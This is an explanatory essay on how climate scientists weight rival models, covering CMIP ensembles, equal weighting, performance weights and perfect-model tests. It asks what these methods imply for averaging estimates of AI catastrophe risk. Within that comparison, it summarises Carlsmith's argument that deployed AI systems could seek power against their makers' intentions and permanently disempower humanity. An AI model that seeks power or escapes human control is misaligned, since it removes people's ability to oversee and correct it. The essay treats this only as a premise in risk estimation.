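# Weighting climate models, and what it teaches about weighing rival models of AI catastrophe

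## Climate ensembles and the kinds of AI risk model

Climate scientists project warming with dozens of computer models, and the models disagree. One model in recent use projects that the planet would eventually warm by 5.6 °C if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled and stayed there, while another projects 2.6 °C. The emission cuts governments need to make now depend on which figure is nearer the truth. *A network-based constraint to evaluate climate sensitivity* reports no systematic convergence between models. It finds a wider range of results in the generation used for the latest assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations' climate science body, than in the generation before.

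People who estimate the risk of a catastrophe from AI, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of human control over the future, face the same difficulty with much less evidence. AI researchers in a large survey gave probabilities from 0% to 100%, as Kauk (2026) notes in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Here too, decisions are already being made. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for developers of the most advanced systems to model systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, but it does not define those methods. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, find no consensus on what they are.

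Over about two decades of debate, climate scientists have developed techniques for combining rival models. They average the models, giving more weight to those that match observations and less to near-copies of other models, and they dispute what the remaining disagreement means. It is an open question how much of this could help someone who holds several rival accounts of AI catastrophe, and the answer depends on details of both kinds of model.

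### What a climate model is, and what CMIP does

A climate model is a computer program that divides the atmosphere, ocean, land and ice into a grid and calculates, step by step through time, how air, water and heat move between the cells. It uses the equations of motion and thermodynamics, which are not in dispute, but processes smaller than a grid cell are harder to model. The finest grids now have cells around a quarter of a degree wide (Dunne, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025, *An evolving Coupled Model Intercomparison Project phase 7 (CMIP7) and Fast Track*), which is some 28 km at the equator. Most clouds are smaller than that, so modellers use a formula to estimate the average effect of the clouds in each cell, and more than one formula is defensible.

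Groups also differ over which processes to include. Only one model in the last completed round of comparisons represented soil microbes explicitly, and Dunne and colleagues note that its soil carbon was among the most biased, so including more processes does not always make a model better. *Structural uncertainty* is doubt about which processes a model should contain and how they connect. *Parameter uncertainty* is doubt only about the numbers within a fixed structure, such as the rate at which cloud droplets turn into rain.

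The Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP) makes the resulting differences comparable. For four decades it has set common experiments, which modelling centres run with the same inputs, and the centres publish the results for anyone to use (Dingley, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026, *How CMIP7 will shape the next wave of climate science*). To take part, a centre must first run a compulsory set. One run holds conditions at their 1850 values for four centuries or more, to show how the model drifts and fluctuates on its own. Another abruptly quadruples carbon dioxide and follows the response for 300 years. A third raises carbon dioxide by 1% a year. The historical run simulates 1850 to 2021 with the greenhouse gases, volcanic eruptions and solar changes of those years, and is the one scientists can compare with measurements.

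*ClimDetect* (2024) counts over 100 models from more than 50 groups in the sixth phase, CMIP6. The seventh is in progress. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (2026) reports that centres made the first runs in the spring of 2026, and the programme of an EERIE seminar, *All things CMIP7* (2026), shows that researchers were discussing results from the first submitted data by mid-November. Published work on weighting models therefore uses CMIP6 and earlier phases.

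A *multi-model ensemble* is a set of different models run on the same question. Climate scientists call the CMIP ensemble an *ensemble of opportunity* because CMIP collected the models that were available instead of designing a sample. Each centre had built the best model it could, often borrowing from other centres. *On combining climate models into weighted ensembles* (Grusdt, Perrette and Robinson) identifies three problems with such an ensemble: its members do not cover the whole range of plausible outcomes, their coverage within that range is uneven, and they depend on one another in ways that are hard to trace.

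Two climate projections can disagree for three reasons, and the weighting debate is about only one of them. *Scenario uncertainty* is uncertainty about what people will do. CMIP7 has seven emissions scenarios, from a high one in which countries roll back their climate policies to a very low one that ends the century close to 1.5 °C of warming. Dingley and colleagues stress that these are not forecasts. Scientists keep this uncertainty out of the models by projecting how much warming would follow if emissions took a given path.

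*Natural variability* is the run of warm and cold years that would occur without human influence. Modellers measure it by running a single model many times from slightly different starting states. *Projected rapid response of stratospheric temperature to stringent climate mitigation* used at least 50 runs of a single European model for each scenario. Knutti, Sedláček and colleagues (2017) write in *A climate model projection weighting scheme accounting for performance and interdependence* that this variability is nearly irreducible more than five to ten years ahead.

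*Model uncertainty* remains after the scenario is fixed and the climate's natural variability is averaged out. It comes from incomplete understanding of the climate and from the different choices modellers make as a result. Knutti and colleagues think it is often the largest source of uncertainty for large regions and long periods.

### Three models and one number

*Climate sensitivity*, the eventual global warming caused by doubling the carbon dioxide in the air, is the number that best sums up a model's behaviour. Modellers use the quadrupling run to estimate where the temperature would finally settle, then halve the rise, because quadrupling is two doublings and each adds roughly the same warming. *Bayesian weighting of climate models based on climate sensitivity* reports that the IPCC's best estimate for the real Earth, drawn from several lines of evidence, is 3 °C, with a likely range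 of 2.5 to 4 °C.

Among the CMIP6 models listed in the stratospheric temperature study, Canada's CanESM5 has a sensitivity of 5.64 °C, the European consortium model EC-Earth3 has 4.10 °C, and Japan's MIROC6 has 2.60 °C. With equal weights, the mean of these three is (5.64 + 4.10 + 2.60) / 3, or 4.11 °C.

A *weighted mean* multiplies each result by a weight and adds the products, with weights that sum to one. Suppose somebody had reason to trust the models in the proportions 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, which are invented for illustration. The mean becomes 0.2 × 5.64 + 0.3 × 4.10 + 0.5 × 2.60, or 3.66 °C. That is almost half a degree lower than the unweighted mean, although the models themselves are unchanged.

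*Ensemble spread* is the range or the standard deviation of the results. The range here is 3.04 °C under any weights that keep both end models in. The standard deviation, the typical distance of a model from the mean, is 1.24 °C with equal weights and 1.18 °C with the invented ones. So a fairly strong preference for one model can shift the centre a good deal while barely narrowing the spread.

### What equal weights assume

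Climate scientists call giving every model the same weight *model democracy*, or "one model, one vote". Knutti and colleagues argue that this practice, though it looks neutral, rests on four assumptions: that the models are reasonably independent of each other, that they are equally plausible, that they are distributed around reality, and that the range of their results represents what scientists believe the uncertainty to be. They write that, strictly speaking, none of these assumptions holds.

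Climate models are not independent, because modelling centres share ideas and large pieces of code. CanESM5, for instance, exists in two versions with slightly different physics. Counting both as separate models with the same sensitivity would raise the equal-weight mean of the small ensemble above from 4.11 to 4.50 °C without any new evidence about the climate.

Climate models are not equally plausible, because some reproduce the present climate much worse than others. A few in the ensemble that Knutti and colleagues examined simulated almost no September sea ice in the present-day Arctic, which makes them poorly suited to predicting when the ice will disappear.

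If climate models scattered around reality, each with its own independent error, the errors would tend to cancel when averaged, and the mean of a hundred models would be about ten times as accurate as a single one. But models with common structural limitations share some errors, which averaging doesn't remove.

An ensemble's range would be too broad if it included a model of Venus, to use an example from Knutti and colleagues, and could be too narrow if all its models omitted the same process. They do not know which is the case, and think it may differ by variable, region and time scale. Instead of counting every model equally, they propose giving more weight to models that fit observations better and less to models that resemble others.

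### The kinds of AI risk model

An *AI risk model*, broadly defined, is any explicit account, numerical or written, of how AI could lead to catastrophe and how likely that is. These models have no counterpart to CMIP, because no one has designed a common experiment for them and they produce different kinds of output. Jackson and colleagues report that 22 specialists at a workshop did not agree on which model structure suits which risk. They add that if several groups modelled the same scenario with different structures, comparing the outputs would itself be a problem.

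The best-known kind of model multiplies a chain of probabilities. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, breaks one path to catastrophe into six premises. On this path, AI systems pursue objectives their makers did not intend and take control from humanity by 2070. These systems outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as research, strategy or persuasion, and make plans with a realistic understanding of what power would gain them.

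| Premise | Probability, given all the premises above it | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
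| This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
| That outcome is an existential catastrophe, one that drastically cuts the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

The output is one probability, about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised it to more than 10%, in a note that gives no new figures for the premises. Each premise's probability is conditional on the earlier premises being true, so the probabilities can be multiplied even if the premises aren't independent. The author must still properly imagine the earlier premises being true when estimating each probability, and Carlsmith names this step as a likely source of bias because people may treat the premises as less correlated than they are.

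He also tried low-end and high-end figures for every premise, and the total ranged from about 1% to about 40%. This range reflects parameter uncertainty, because the six premises stayed the same. To test the structure, he restated the argument as three premises with probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which again multiply to about 5%. The agreement is weak evidence because he chose the numbers with consistency in mind. He treats the product of the six premises as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two, because power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of the premises were false.

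Carlsmith's first premise is a forecast of dates, and a family of timeline models forecasts only dates. Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, which Open Philanthropy released in 2020, estimates how much computation it would take to train an AI system able to transform the economy, then projects how quickly computation gets cheaper and budgets grow. The result is a probability for each year that somebody can afford the training run. Getting from these probabilities to a risk of catastrophe requires further premises. The research group Epoch AI has since weighted several timeline models against each other.

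Base-rate estimates use the frequency of similar events, called a reference class, without modeling the mechanism. Tom Davidson's 2021 report on semi-informative priors, also for Open Philanthropy, estimates the yearly chance of human-level AI partly from how often other ambitious research aims have succeeded. The record of harm itself is mostly empty. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that the lack of biological attacks in recent years puts an upper bound on their frequency. If some type of event had a yearly chance above 9.5%, for example, there would be less than a 5% chance of going thirty years without one. A base rate therefore gives either a frequency or an upper bound on one, and the bound can be high even when the event has never happened.

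Murray and colleagues propose a scenario-based risk estimate, which borrows from nuclear and financial risk assessment. They choose representative scenarios by actor, target and method of attack, and break each into quantities that are measurable in principle: how many actors attempt it, how often each one tries, how likely each step of the attack is to succeed, and how much damage a successful attack does. With invented figures, 100 groups making two attempts a year, each with a 5% chance of success and $10 million of damage per success, would cause an average of $100 million of damage a year. They first estimate these quantities for a world without AI assistance, then ask experts how the figures would change if attackers had help from an AI system with a given score on a benchmark, a standardised test of ability. Each estimate is a range, and a computer draws from all the ranges thousands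 of times to produce a distribution of harm. From this they can state, for example, "an X% probability of more than $Y of damage a year". They have applied the method to cyberattacks and intend it for loss of control as well, but don't claim that it works for slower, more diffuse harms.

A Bayesian network links uncertain factors in a web, rather than in the single sequence of steps that makes up an attack scenario. Each factor is a node, arrows show which factors influence which, and each node has a table giving its probability for every combination of the factors that feed it. Jackson and colleagues describe a network for AI-enabled cyber threats that includes defensive measures as well as the attackers' abilities. It outputs the probability that a threat crosses a threshold at which regulators would act, for instance by demanding an audit, and analysts can update that probability when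 a new test result or incident report comes in. The network represents dependence between factors explicitly, whereas most current risk models assume independence with little justification. But someone has to supply the probabilities in the tables, and a node with ten yes-or-no influences needs 1,024 of them. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, such as attackers adapting to defenders who adapt to attackers.

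All these models rely on people's judgement for many of their numbers. Experts can also estimate the probability of catastrophe directly, without a model. Kauk reports the answers of 1,321 AI researchers who gave a probability that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%. The mean was 16.2%, pulled up by a minority with very high figures, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models, and their answers clustered around 10%, with a standard deviation one fifth of the researchers'. He doubts that these are independent judgements, since 18% of the explanations cited surveys, experts or forecasters, and the rest may draw on them too. A list of probabilities doesn't show the reasoning behind them, so a reader who sees 2% next to 60% can't tell which premise the two respondents disagree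 about.

Written scenarios describe the steps to a catastrophe but usually don't give its probability. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) analyses how AI could cause a civilisation-scale catastrophe and how such a catastrophe could, or could not, become permanent. It gives the probability that a catastrophe C happens and leads to the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as P(C) × (1 − Q), where Q is the chance of avoiding that loss once C has happened. But the paper puts no values into the formula, which it calls an accounting identity and not a risk estimate. It offers instead a set of causal stories and a distinction between how much damage an event does at once and how much of the future it closes off.

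## Equal weighting and the evidence for it

Climate scientists kept using equal weights long after they had listed the faults of model democracy. RealClimate (2018), a blog by climate scientists, describes equal weights as the default in IPCC reports and adds that no one thinks they are optimal. They remain in use partly because a plain average is surprisingly hard to beat, and simple arithmetic explains some of that difficulty.

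### Why the mean beats a typical member

Call the models' results m₁ to mₙ, their mean M and the true value x. The error of any one model splits into two parts, its distance from the mean and the mean's distance from the truth:

mᵢ − x = (mᵢ − M) + (M − x)

Square both sides and average over all the models. The cross term, 2(mᵢ − M)(M − x), averages to zero because the models' deviations from their own mean cancel. That leaves

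average of (mᵢ − x)² = (M − x)² + average of (mᵢ − M)²

The average squared error of an ensemble's members equals the squared error of their mean plus their variance. Suppose three models give results of 2, 3 and 5 when the truth is 3.5. Their squared errors are 2.25, 0.25 and 2.25, which average 1.58. Their mean is 3.33, with a squared error of only 0.03, and their variance is 1.56. Apart from rounding, these last two numbers add up to 1.58.

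A variance cannot be negative, so the mean's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error. Sometimes the mean beats every member. If two models give 2 and 4 and the truth is 3, the mean is exactly right. But if they give 4 and 5, the errors have the same sign and can't cancel, so the mean of 4.5 is further from the truth than the model that gave 4. It is hard to know beforehand which model will be closer. Weigel points out in a 2011 lecture, *Multimodels on seasonal and multidecadal time-scales*, that models' strengths vary with the place, the variable and the starting conditions, so over many forecasts the average usually beats relying on any one model.

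This argument supports averaging but doesn't favour *equal* weights. The same algebra works for any weights that sum to one, provided the averages on both sides use those weights, so the choice of weights needs a different kind of evidence.

The arithmetic also doesn't determine how much averaging helps. In *Challenges in combining projections from multiple climate models*, Knutti, Furrer and colleagues (2009) averaged random subsets of increasing size from the models in CMIP3, an earlier phase of CMIP, and measured the typical local error in present-day temperature. The error fell considerably up to about five models and hardly at all after ten. More than half of the error would remain even with infinitely many models of the same quality. With 22 models, the error was two to three times as large as it would have been if the models' errors were independent, because many models were wrong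 in the same places.

They also found that an average of the few best models beat the average of all of them. This isn't strong evidence against equal weighting, because they picked the best models using the same temperature record on which they then scored them, whereas a forecaster has to pick models before the outcome is known.

### Pooling overconfident models

Weigel's lecture describes a second benefit of averaging, for forecasts that give a range. A seasonal forecasting system predicts conditions a few months ahead by running one model many times from slightly different starting states. The spread of the runs should match the real uncertainty of the weather, but it is often too narrow and centred on the wrong value, so the forecast is overconfident.

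In Weigel's simplified account, the real outcome is a predictable signal plus unpredictable noise. Each run of a forecasting system is the same signal, plus an error shared by all of that system's runs, plus a little noise of its own. When forecasters pool several systems, the shared errors point in different directions, which widens the pooled spread and brings its centre nearer to the signal.

To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose the standard deviation is 1 for the real noise, 0.6 for the runs within each system, and 0.8 for the shifts across systems.

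| Systems pooled, with independent shifts | Typical spread of the pooled runs | Typical distance from their centre to the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 1.28 |
| 2 | 0.82 | 1.15 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 1.08 |
| Very many | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one system, the outcome typically falls more than twice as far from the centre as the spread would suggest, but this gap disappears when there are very many systems. If every system had the same shift, however, the first row would apply to a pool of any size.

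This is how a pool can beat even its best member on scores that reward well-calibrated ranges, and how adding a poor system can improve the result. Adding a poor system only helps if it is poor because it is overconfident. A model that cannot simulate El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, misses part of the predictable signal, and adding it to models that can simulate it makes the forecast worse. Pooling also doesn't help if the ranges were already right. If past outcomes are available, forecasters can correct overconfidence without a pool by stretching a single system's range until it fits them. Weigel reports that this often works as well as pooling or better, because the errors of real systems are often highly correlated.

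### When weights win and when they lose

Seasonal forecasters can test unequal weights against equal ones because they get a new outcome every year. Weigel, Knutti and colleagues (2010) did this in *Risks of model weighting in multi-model climate projections* with two forecasting systems, one from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and one from the UK's Met Office. They used hindcasts, which are forecasts of past seasons made as though the outcome were unknown. These covered near-ground temperatures from June to August, forecast a month ahead, for 1960 to 2001. For each location, they chose the weights that would have worked best over 40, 20 or 10 years of hindcasts, and they also tried random weights for comparison.

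Weigel reports in the lecture that, averaged over the globe, the equal-weight combination had substantially higher skill than either system alone. Weights based on the full 40 years raised the skill further. With less training data, the weights became less certain and their advantage over equal weights shrank. Weights based on less than 20 years did worse than equal ones. This was an easy case, because dividing the weight between two systems takes only one number at each point.

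Badly chosen weights can add more error than ideal weights remove. Suppose two models have independent errors that average zero, with average squared errors of 1 and 2. Equal weights give a combined squared error of 0.75. The ideal weights, two thirds for the better model and one third for the worse, reduce it to 0.67. Reversing those weights by mistake raises it to 1.00, an increase three times as large as the possible reduction. Giving all the weight to the better model also results in 1.00. Unequal weights improve on equal weights only if they are closer to the ideal, which in this example means giving the better model a weight between 1/2 and 5/6, and any weight outside that range does worse.

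The argument for equal weighting weakens as the models become more unequal in accuracy. If the first model's squared error is 1 and the second's is 9, equal weights give a squared error of 2.5, almost three times the 0.9 that ideal weights give.

Weigel and colleagues examined the same trade-off in a toy model of climate change. They combined two models over a range of relative skill, using ideal, equal, random and worst possible weights. They found that wrong weights could lose more information than ideal weights could gain, particularly when natural variability is high. They thought equal weighting might well be "the better and more transparent way to go" for many applications, though they did not conclude that good weights are impossible for climate projections.

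Climate projections are a much harder case than seasonal forecasts because the outcome is a single change over many decades. In the lecture slides *Multimodels on seasonal to multidecadal time-scales* (2011), Weigel compares the problem to finding the probability that a die lands on one. A seasonal forecaster can throw the die repeatedly, but a climate scientist gets one throw and has to judge the die by its characteristics, without being sure which of them matter.

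Attempts to weight climate models have had mixed results. In *Weight assignment in regional climate models* (2010), Christensen, Kjellström and colleagues combined six measures of performance into a weight for each of a set of European regional models. They found no compelling evidence that the weighted models described even the average climate better than equally weighted ones did.

Reto Knutti, a co-author of the 2010 warning, later helped make the case for weighting. In their 2017 paper, Knutti and colleagues accept that relying on one or a few models can produce a biased or overconfident result. They consider this a major problem only when the weight is unrelated to the quantity being projected and either there are few models or a few of them carry most of the weight. They support their own scheme with a perfect-model test, in which they treat one model as the truth and check whether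 the others, once weighted, predict its future. Collins, in *Still weighting to break the model democracy*, a commentary on their paper, agrees that equal weighting is flawed but calls the scheme "not the final word". Collins notes that Knutti and colleagues had applied it to Arctic sea ice, where known errors in the models are strongly related to the projection. Average rainfall is harder, since in places the models disagree even about whether it will rise or fall.

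### The forecast combination puzzle

Economists had the same problem decades earlier. In 1969 Bates and Granger derived the weights that minimise the error of a combined forecast, but those weights performed poorly in practice. In 2004 Stock and Watson named this the *forecast combination puzzle*, which they defined as the "repeated finding that simple combination forecasts outperform sophisticated adaptive combination methods" (quoted in *Corrected Forecast Combinations*, 2026).

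Elliott and Liao (2025), in *Combining Forecasts*, compared optimal weights with a plain average using half a century of American forecasts of economic growth. They formed every possible group of three forecasters who had made predictions for more than 40 of the same quarters, which gave 6,648 groups. The optimal weights necessarily beat the average on the data used to estimate them, but on new data the plain average did better in about half the groups.

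Their explanation compares the error that ideal weights could remove with the error that estimating the weights adds. With m forecasters and T past outcomes, estimation adds roughly (m − 1)/T of the error under ideal weights, which is 6% for seven forecasters and 100 outcomes. To estimate the possible gain, Elliott and Liao drew random correlation patterns for equally accurate forecasters whose errors are not negatively correlated, as was roughly true of the real forecasters. In the vast majority of cases, ideal weights improved on the equal-weighted average by less than 5%. Even with 200 past outcomes, a large number for this kind of exercise, estimation added more error than ideal weights could remove in 90% of cases for seven forecasters.

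Large gains over the plain average are possible when one group of forecasters is much better than the rest, or when several forecasts are nearly identical. In the worst case found for the plain average, the best remedy was to discard some forecasts and average the others equally.

Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2025) do not accept estimation error as the whole explanation. In *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, they attribute the puzzle to how researchers produce and test combinations.

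Some of the most recent evidence comes from epidemic forecasting. In *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts*, Frutos, Hines and colleagues (2026) compared ways of combining teams' forecasts of US hospital admissions for influenza over three seasons. They tested the official combination, an unweighted median, against six alternatives that weighted the teams by their accuracy over the previous two, four or six weeks. A weighted version did best in every season, but the best one changed from season to season. A median weighted on six weeks of results beat the unweighted one nationally by 3% and 9% in the first two seasons, but its success did not carry over to the third, when it did 8% worse.

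The potential losses from weighting were also larger than the gains. In the 2022–23 season, the best weighted version improved the national score by 3%, while the worst had an error score 3.59 times that of the unweighted median. Weighting may not account for all of that increase, because the worst version was a mean, which a few extreme forecasts can distort much more than a median.

Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026), in *The influence of ensemble size and composition*, found much the same for COVID-19 cases and deaths in five European countries. Keeping only the three to ten models with the best scores over the past four weeks brought no consistent improvement over an unweighted median of all the models, whether or not the selected models were also weighted. They suggest that a model's recent success may not reliably predict how well it will forecast next. They advise organisers to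 collect about four to six models and take the unweighted median. They add that their pool contained no clearly poor or near-identical models, so they can't say whether selection would help in a pool that did.

More sophisticated weights can outperform equal weights. *A disease-agnostic approach to ensemble learning for infectious disease forecasting* presents a method that learns which models do well in which circumstances. The method beat equal weights in a strong majority of 11 disease applications. The paper proposes it for new epidemics, where no historical data exist and forecasters typically use equal weights.

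### The political case for equal votes

Climate assessments also have a political reason to treat models equally. The IPCC writes for governments, many of which fund their own modelling centres. Knutti and colleagues observe that some people consider it inappropriate to eliminate models from an international assessment, and that there is no consensus on how to do it. Weigel calls multi-model ensembles "politically attractive" because they allow the results of different centres to count jointly. Assessors who ranked the models would have to justify their criterion to every centre they marked down. Equal weighting avoids that dispute, but this does not show that the resulting average is accurate.

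When each model gets one vote, a centre or country with several models gets several votes. The CMIP3 ensemble, which the IPCC used for its 2007 report, had 23 models from 16 institutions in 11 countries. Its membership depended on which centres had the interest and resources to take part, and this affected the results. The projections for 2100 seemed less certain under two lower-emission scenarios than under a high one, although uncertainty normally grows with warming. Knutti, Furrer and colleagues traced this to the smaller number of models that had run the high scenario. When they kept only the models that had run all three scenarios, the uncertainty of the lower two shrank strongly.

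The 2017 paper proposes avoiding part of the political difficulty by asking which models are adequate for predicting a particular quantity, rather than which model is best. One centre's model might then get more weight for sea ice and another's for rainfall. No model would lose weight for every purpose unless it had a basic fault, such as failing to conserve energy or water.

### One vote each for AI risk models

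Nobody can estimate weights for AI risk models from past AI catastrophes, because there haven't been any. In Elliott and Liao's formula, T would be zero and the error from estimating weights would have no limit. Equal weights therefore seem a natural fallback, but the evidence for them comes mostly from forecasts that addressed the same question with broadly similar accuracy. AI risk models often address different questions, and some may be far worse than others, which is when equal weighting does the most harm. The evidence also compares equal weights with weights calculated from past performance, not with weights that a careful reader assigned after checking each model's reasoning.

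The squared-error identity still holds for probabilities, but a catastrophe either happens or doesn't, so the outcome is 1 or 0 and every probability lies on the same side of it. The errors on that single outcome therefore cannot cancel, and the mean can beat a typical model but never the closest one. Pooling would correct the models' overconfidence only to the extent that the modelers had made independent mistakes.

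A more basic problem is deciding what counts as one model. CMIP has an imperfect answer, which is that a model is whatever a centre submits as one. For AI risk there is no such convention. Suppose somebody averages Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5% with the mean answer of 16.2% in the survey of AI researchers that Kauk reports, ignoring for the moment that the two define the catastrophe differently. With one vote each, the result is about 11%. If Carlsmith's shorter argument with three premises, which also gives about 5%, counts as a model of its own, the result falls to about 9%. If each of the 1,321 researchers gets a vote and Carlsmith gets one too, it rises to about 16%. All three calculations use equal weights and the same evidence. (An average of the probabilities is itself only one possible pooling rule.)

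The result would also depend on who publishes. A climate model takes a large team and a supercomputer, which limits how many models any one group can add to the ensemble. An AI risk model can be an essay with six numbers, so a prolific author or a well-funded organisation could supply a large share of the models without intending to. People who think the risk is negligible probably have less reason to spend months modelling it, so their view might be missing from the average. Written scenarios that give no probability would not count at all, however carefully their authors worked out the steps.

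## Turning a model's fit to observations into a weight

Anyone who gives up equal weights needs a rule for how much each model should count. Knutti and colleagues use a rule, since adopted by several other studies, that gives each model a *performance weight*. This weight falls steeply as the model's simulation of the climate in recent decades moves further from observations. Applying the rule takes several steps, some of which require judgement.

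### From distance to weight

Modellers first choose what to project. Knutti and colleagues chose September temperature and sea ice in the Arctic up to 2100.

Next they choose *diagnostics*, which are observable features of the climate that bear on that quantity. The Arctic study used four:

- the average extent of September sea ice from 1980 to 2013
- the trend in that extent over the same years
- a map of average air temperature near the surface for each month
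- a map of how much those monthly temperatures vary from year to year

Average extent matters because some models have almost no September ice today, and others have more ice in 2100 than the Arctic has now. The trend matters because models that lose ice quickly in the past also tend to lose it quickly in the future. A plausible physical reason is that open water absorbs sunlight that ice would reflect, so melting leads to more melting, and a model in which this feedback is strong will lose ice faster in both periods. The two temperature diagnostics guard against a model that matches the ice record by luck.

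Choosing diagnostics is the hardest step. A model's error in simulating observed rainfall is easy to measure, but there is no agreed way to infer from it how well the model will project the future. A diagnostic can also be relevant to one quantity but not another. Brunner, Pendergrass and colleagues (2020), in *Reduced global warming from CMIP6 projections when weighting models*, ignored whether a model's global average temperature was too high or too low, because that error is unrelated to how much warming the model projects. The same kind of error matters a great deal in the Arctic, because temperature determines where the ice ends.

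The modellers then measure each model's distance from the observations. For each diagnostic, they take the difference between model and observation at every point, square the differences, average them and take the square root. Ice extent and temperature have different units, so Knutti and colleagues divide each distance by the median distance across all the models before combining the four distances into a single number, D.

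The weight is proportional to

exp(−D² / σ²)

where σ is a constant that sets how quickly the weight falls with distance. A perfect match has D = 0 and scores 1. A model at a distance of σ scores a little over a third of that, and one at twice σ scores less than 2%. Dividing every score by their total makes the weights sum to one. (The full formula also divides each score by a term that penalises near-copies of other models.)

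Suppose three models have distances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9, and σ is 0.37. Their scores are 0.518, 0.072 and 0.003, which add up to 0.593, so the weights are about 87%, 12% and 0.5%. The second model is twice as far from the observations as the first but gets only a seventh of the first model's weight, because the formula squares the distance.

To see how much σ matters, suppose also that the three models project 2, 3 and 4 °C of warming.

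| σ | Weights for D = 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 | Weighted mean | Weighted standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100%, 0%, 0% | 2.0 °C | 0.00 °C |
| 0.37 | 87%, 12%, 0.5% | 2.1 °C | 0.35 °C |
| 0.57 | 65%, 28%, 7% | 2.4 °C | 0.62 °C |
| 2 | 36%, 34%, 30% | 2.9 °C | 0.81 °C |
| 10 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 3.0 °C | 0.82 °C |

When σ is very large, D²/σ² is close to zero for every model and all the scores are close to 1, so equal weighting is a special case of the formula. When σ is very small, the best-fitting model gets all the weight. The models rank the same in every row, but the mean changes by 1 °C and the spread falls from 0.82 °C to zero.

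### Setting σ with a perfect-model test

Nobody has observed the climate of 2100, so modellers can't choose the σ that predicts it best. They use simulated futures instead, in the perfect-model test that Knutti and colleagues cited in support of their scheme:

1. Remove one model from the ensemble and treat its simulation of the past as if it were the observed record.
2. Measure how far every other model is from that record, and convert the distances into weights with a trial value of σ.
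3. Use the weighted models to predict the removed model's future.
4. Compare the prediction with the future that the removed model actually simulated.
5. Repeat this with each model in turn as the truth, and then with other values of σ.

Knutti and colleagues scored the predictions by the correlation between predicted and simulated ice extent, which was high and favoured a small σ. But correlation doesn't detect a constant bias or a predicted range that is too narrow, so they also counted how often the simulated outcome fell inside the 5–95% range of the weighted models. This should happen about 90% of the time. It happened less often when σ was below about 0.37, which meant that the weighted ensemble was overconfident. They therefore used 0.37, the strongest weighting that passed this test.

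That figure depends on which models are included. The ensemble contained several runs of some models, as well as closely related models, and a prediction looks better than it should when a near-copy of the "truth" is among the predictors. With only one model per institution, the lowest acceptable σ rose to 0.57, which would widen the projected ranges by about 20%. Knutti and colleagues thought 0.57 might be too cautious, because the weighting then has to be loose enough to capture models with extreme behaviour. They left open whether σ should depend at all on predicting a model that an expert would immediately dismiss. They also said there is no objective way to determine σ, although their conclusions about the Arctic held for different values.

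Sanderson, Wehner and Knutti (2017), in *Skill and independence weighting for multi-model assessments*, faced the same choice when they prepared weights for the US National Climate Assessment. They used 12 diagnostics for North America, including rainfall, humidity and the temperature of the coldest night. In their perfect-model test they removed the obvious relatives of whichever model was standing in for the truth. They expressed σ as a fraction of the distance between the best model and the observations, and found that different aims call for different values:

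- At about 40%, the weighted average matched the *present* climate best.
- At about 70%, it predicted the *future* of the removed models best, with an error 9–10% smaller than without performance weights.
- Below about 80%, the removed model's future fell outside the predicted range too often.

They chose 80% because they considered any risk of a range that was too narrow unacceptable in a national assessment. If they had set σ by the fit to today's climate alone, the weighting would have been about twice as strong as they could justify for projections.

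They also calculated how stronger weighting would change projected global warming by 2080–2100 under high emissions. The projection was 3.9 °C without performance weights, 3.7 °C with σ at 80%, and 3.45 °C with σ at 40%. At 10%, the strongest weighting, two models held 90% of the weight and the projection rose to 4.1 °C, higher than without performance weights.

### Arctic sea ice

Knutti and colleagues applied their weights to CMIP5, the phase before CMIP6, and to older CMIP3 runs, under a scenario of moderate emissions. The unweighted models' range for September Arctic sea ice at the end of the century was too wide to be conclusive. The weighted models lost ice faster and projected a nearly ice-free September by 2100, with a very likely range of zero to about 4 million square kilometres of ice. They also projected up to 2 °C more warming over the central Arctic than the unweighted models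 did.

Knutti and colleagues repeated the calculation with each diagnostic on its own. Each time, the projected ice declined about as fast as in the unweighted case or faster, and the spread shrank strongly. The result is therefore less likely to be an accident of one choice of diagnostic, although all four diagnostics come from the same three decades of Arctic history, which may be unusual. The observed ice shrank faster than the weighted average did, and they suggest that natural variability caused part of the recent loss. If so, weights based only on the trend would favour models that happened to match a run of warm years and exaggerate the decline to come.

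### Global warming

Brunner and colleagues applied a version of the same method to global average temperature, using 129 runs of 33 CMIP6 models. They compared the models with observations from 1980 to 2014 on five diagnostics: the local temperature trend, the geographical patterns of temperature and air pressure, and the year-to-year variability of each.

The temperature trend was the diagnostic most strongly related to future warming, but it was also the noisiest. Trends differed about as much between runs of a single model from different starting states as between different models, so a model could score well or badly by chance. Brunner and colleagues gave the trend half the total influence and split the rest among the other four diagnostics. In perfect-model tests, this mixture gave a good improvement on average with less risk of making a prediction much worse. They set σ at 0.43, the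 average of the values the tests supported for two scenarios and two periods.

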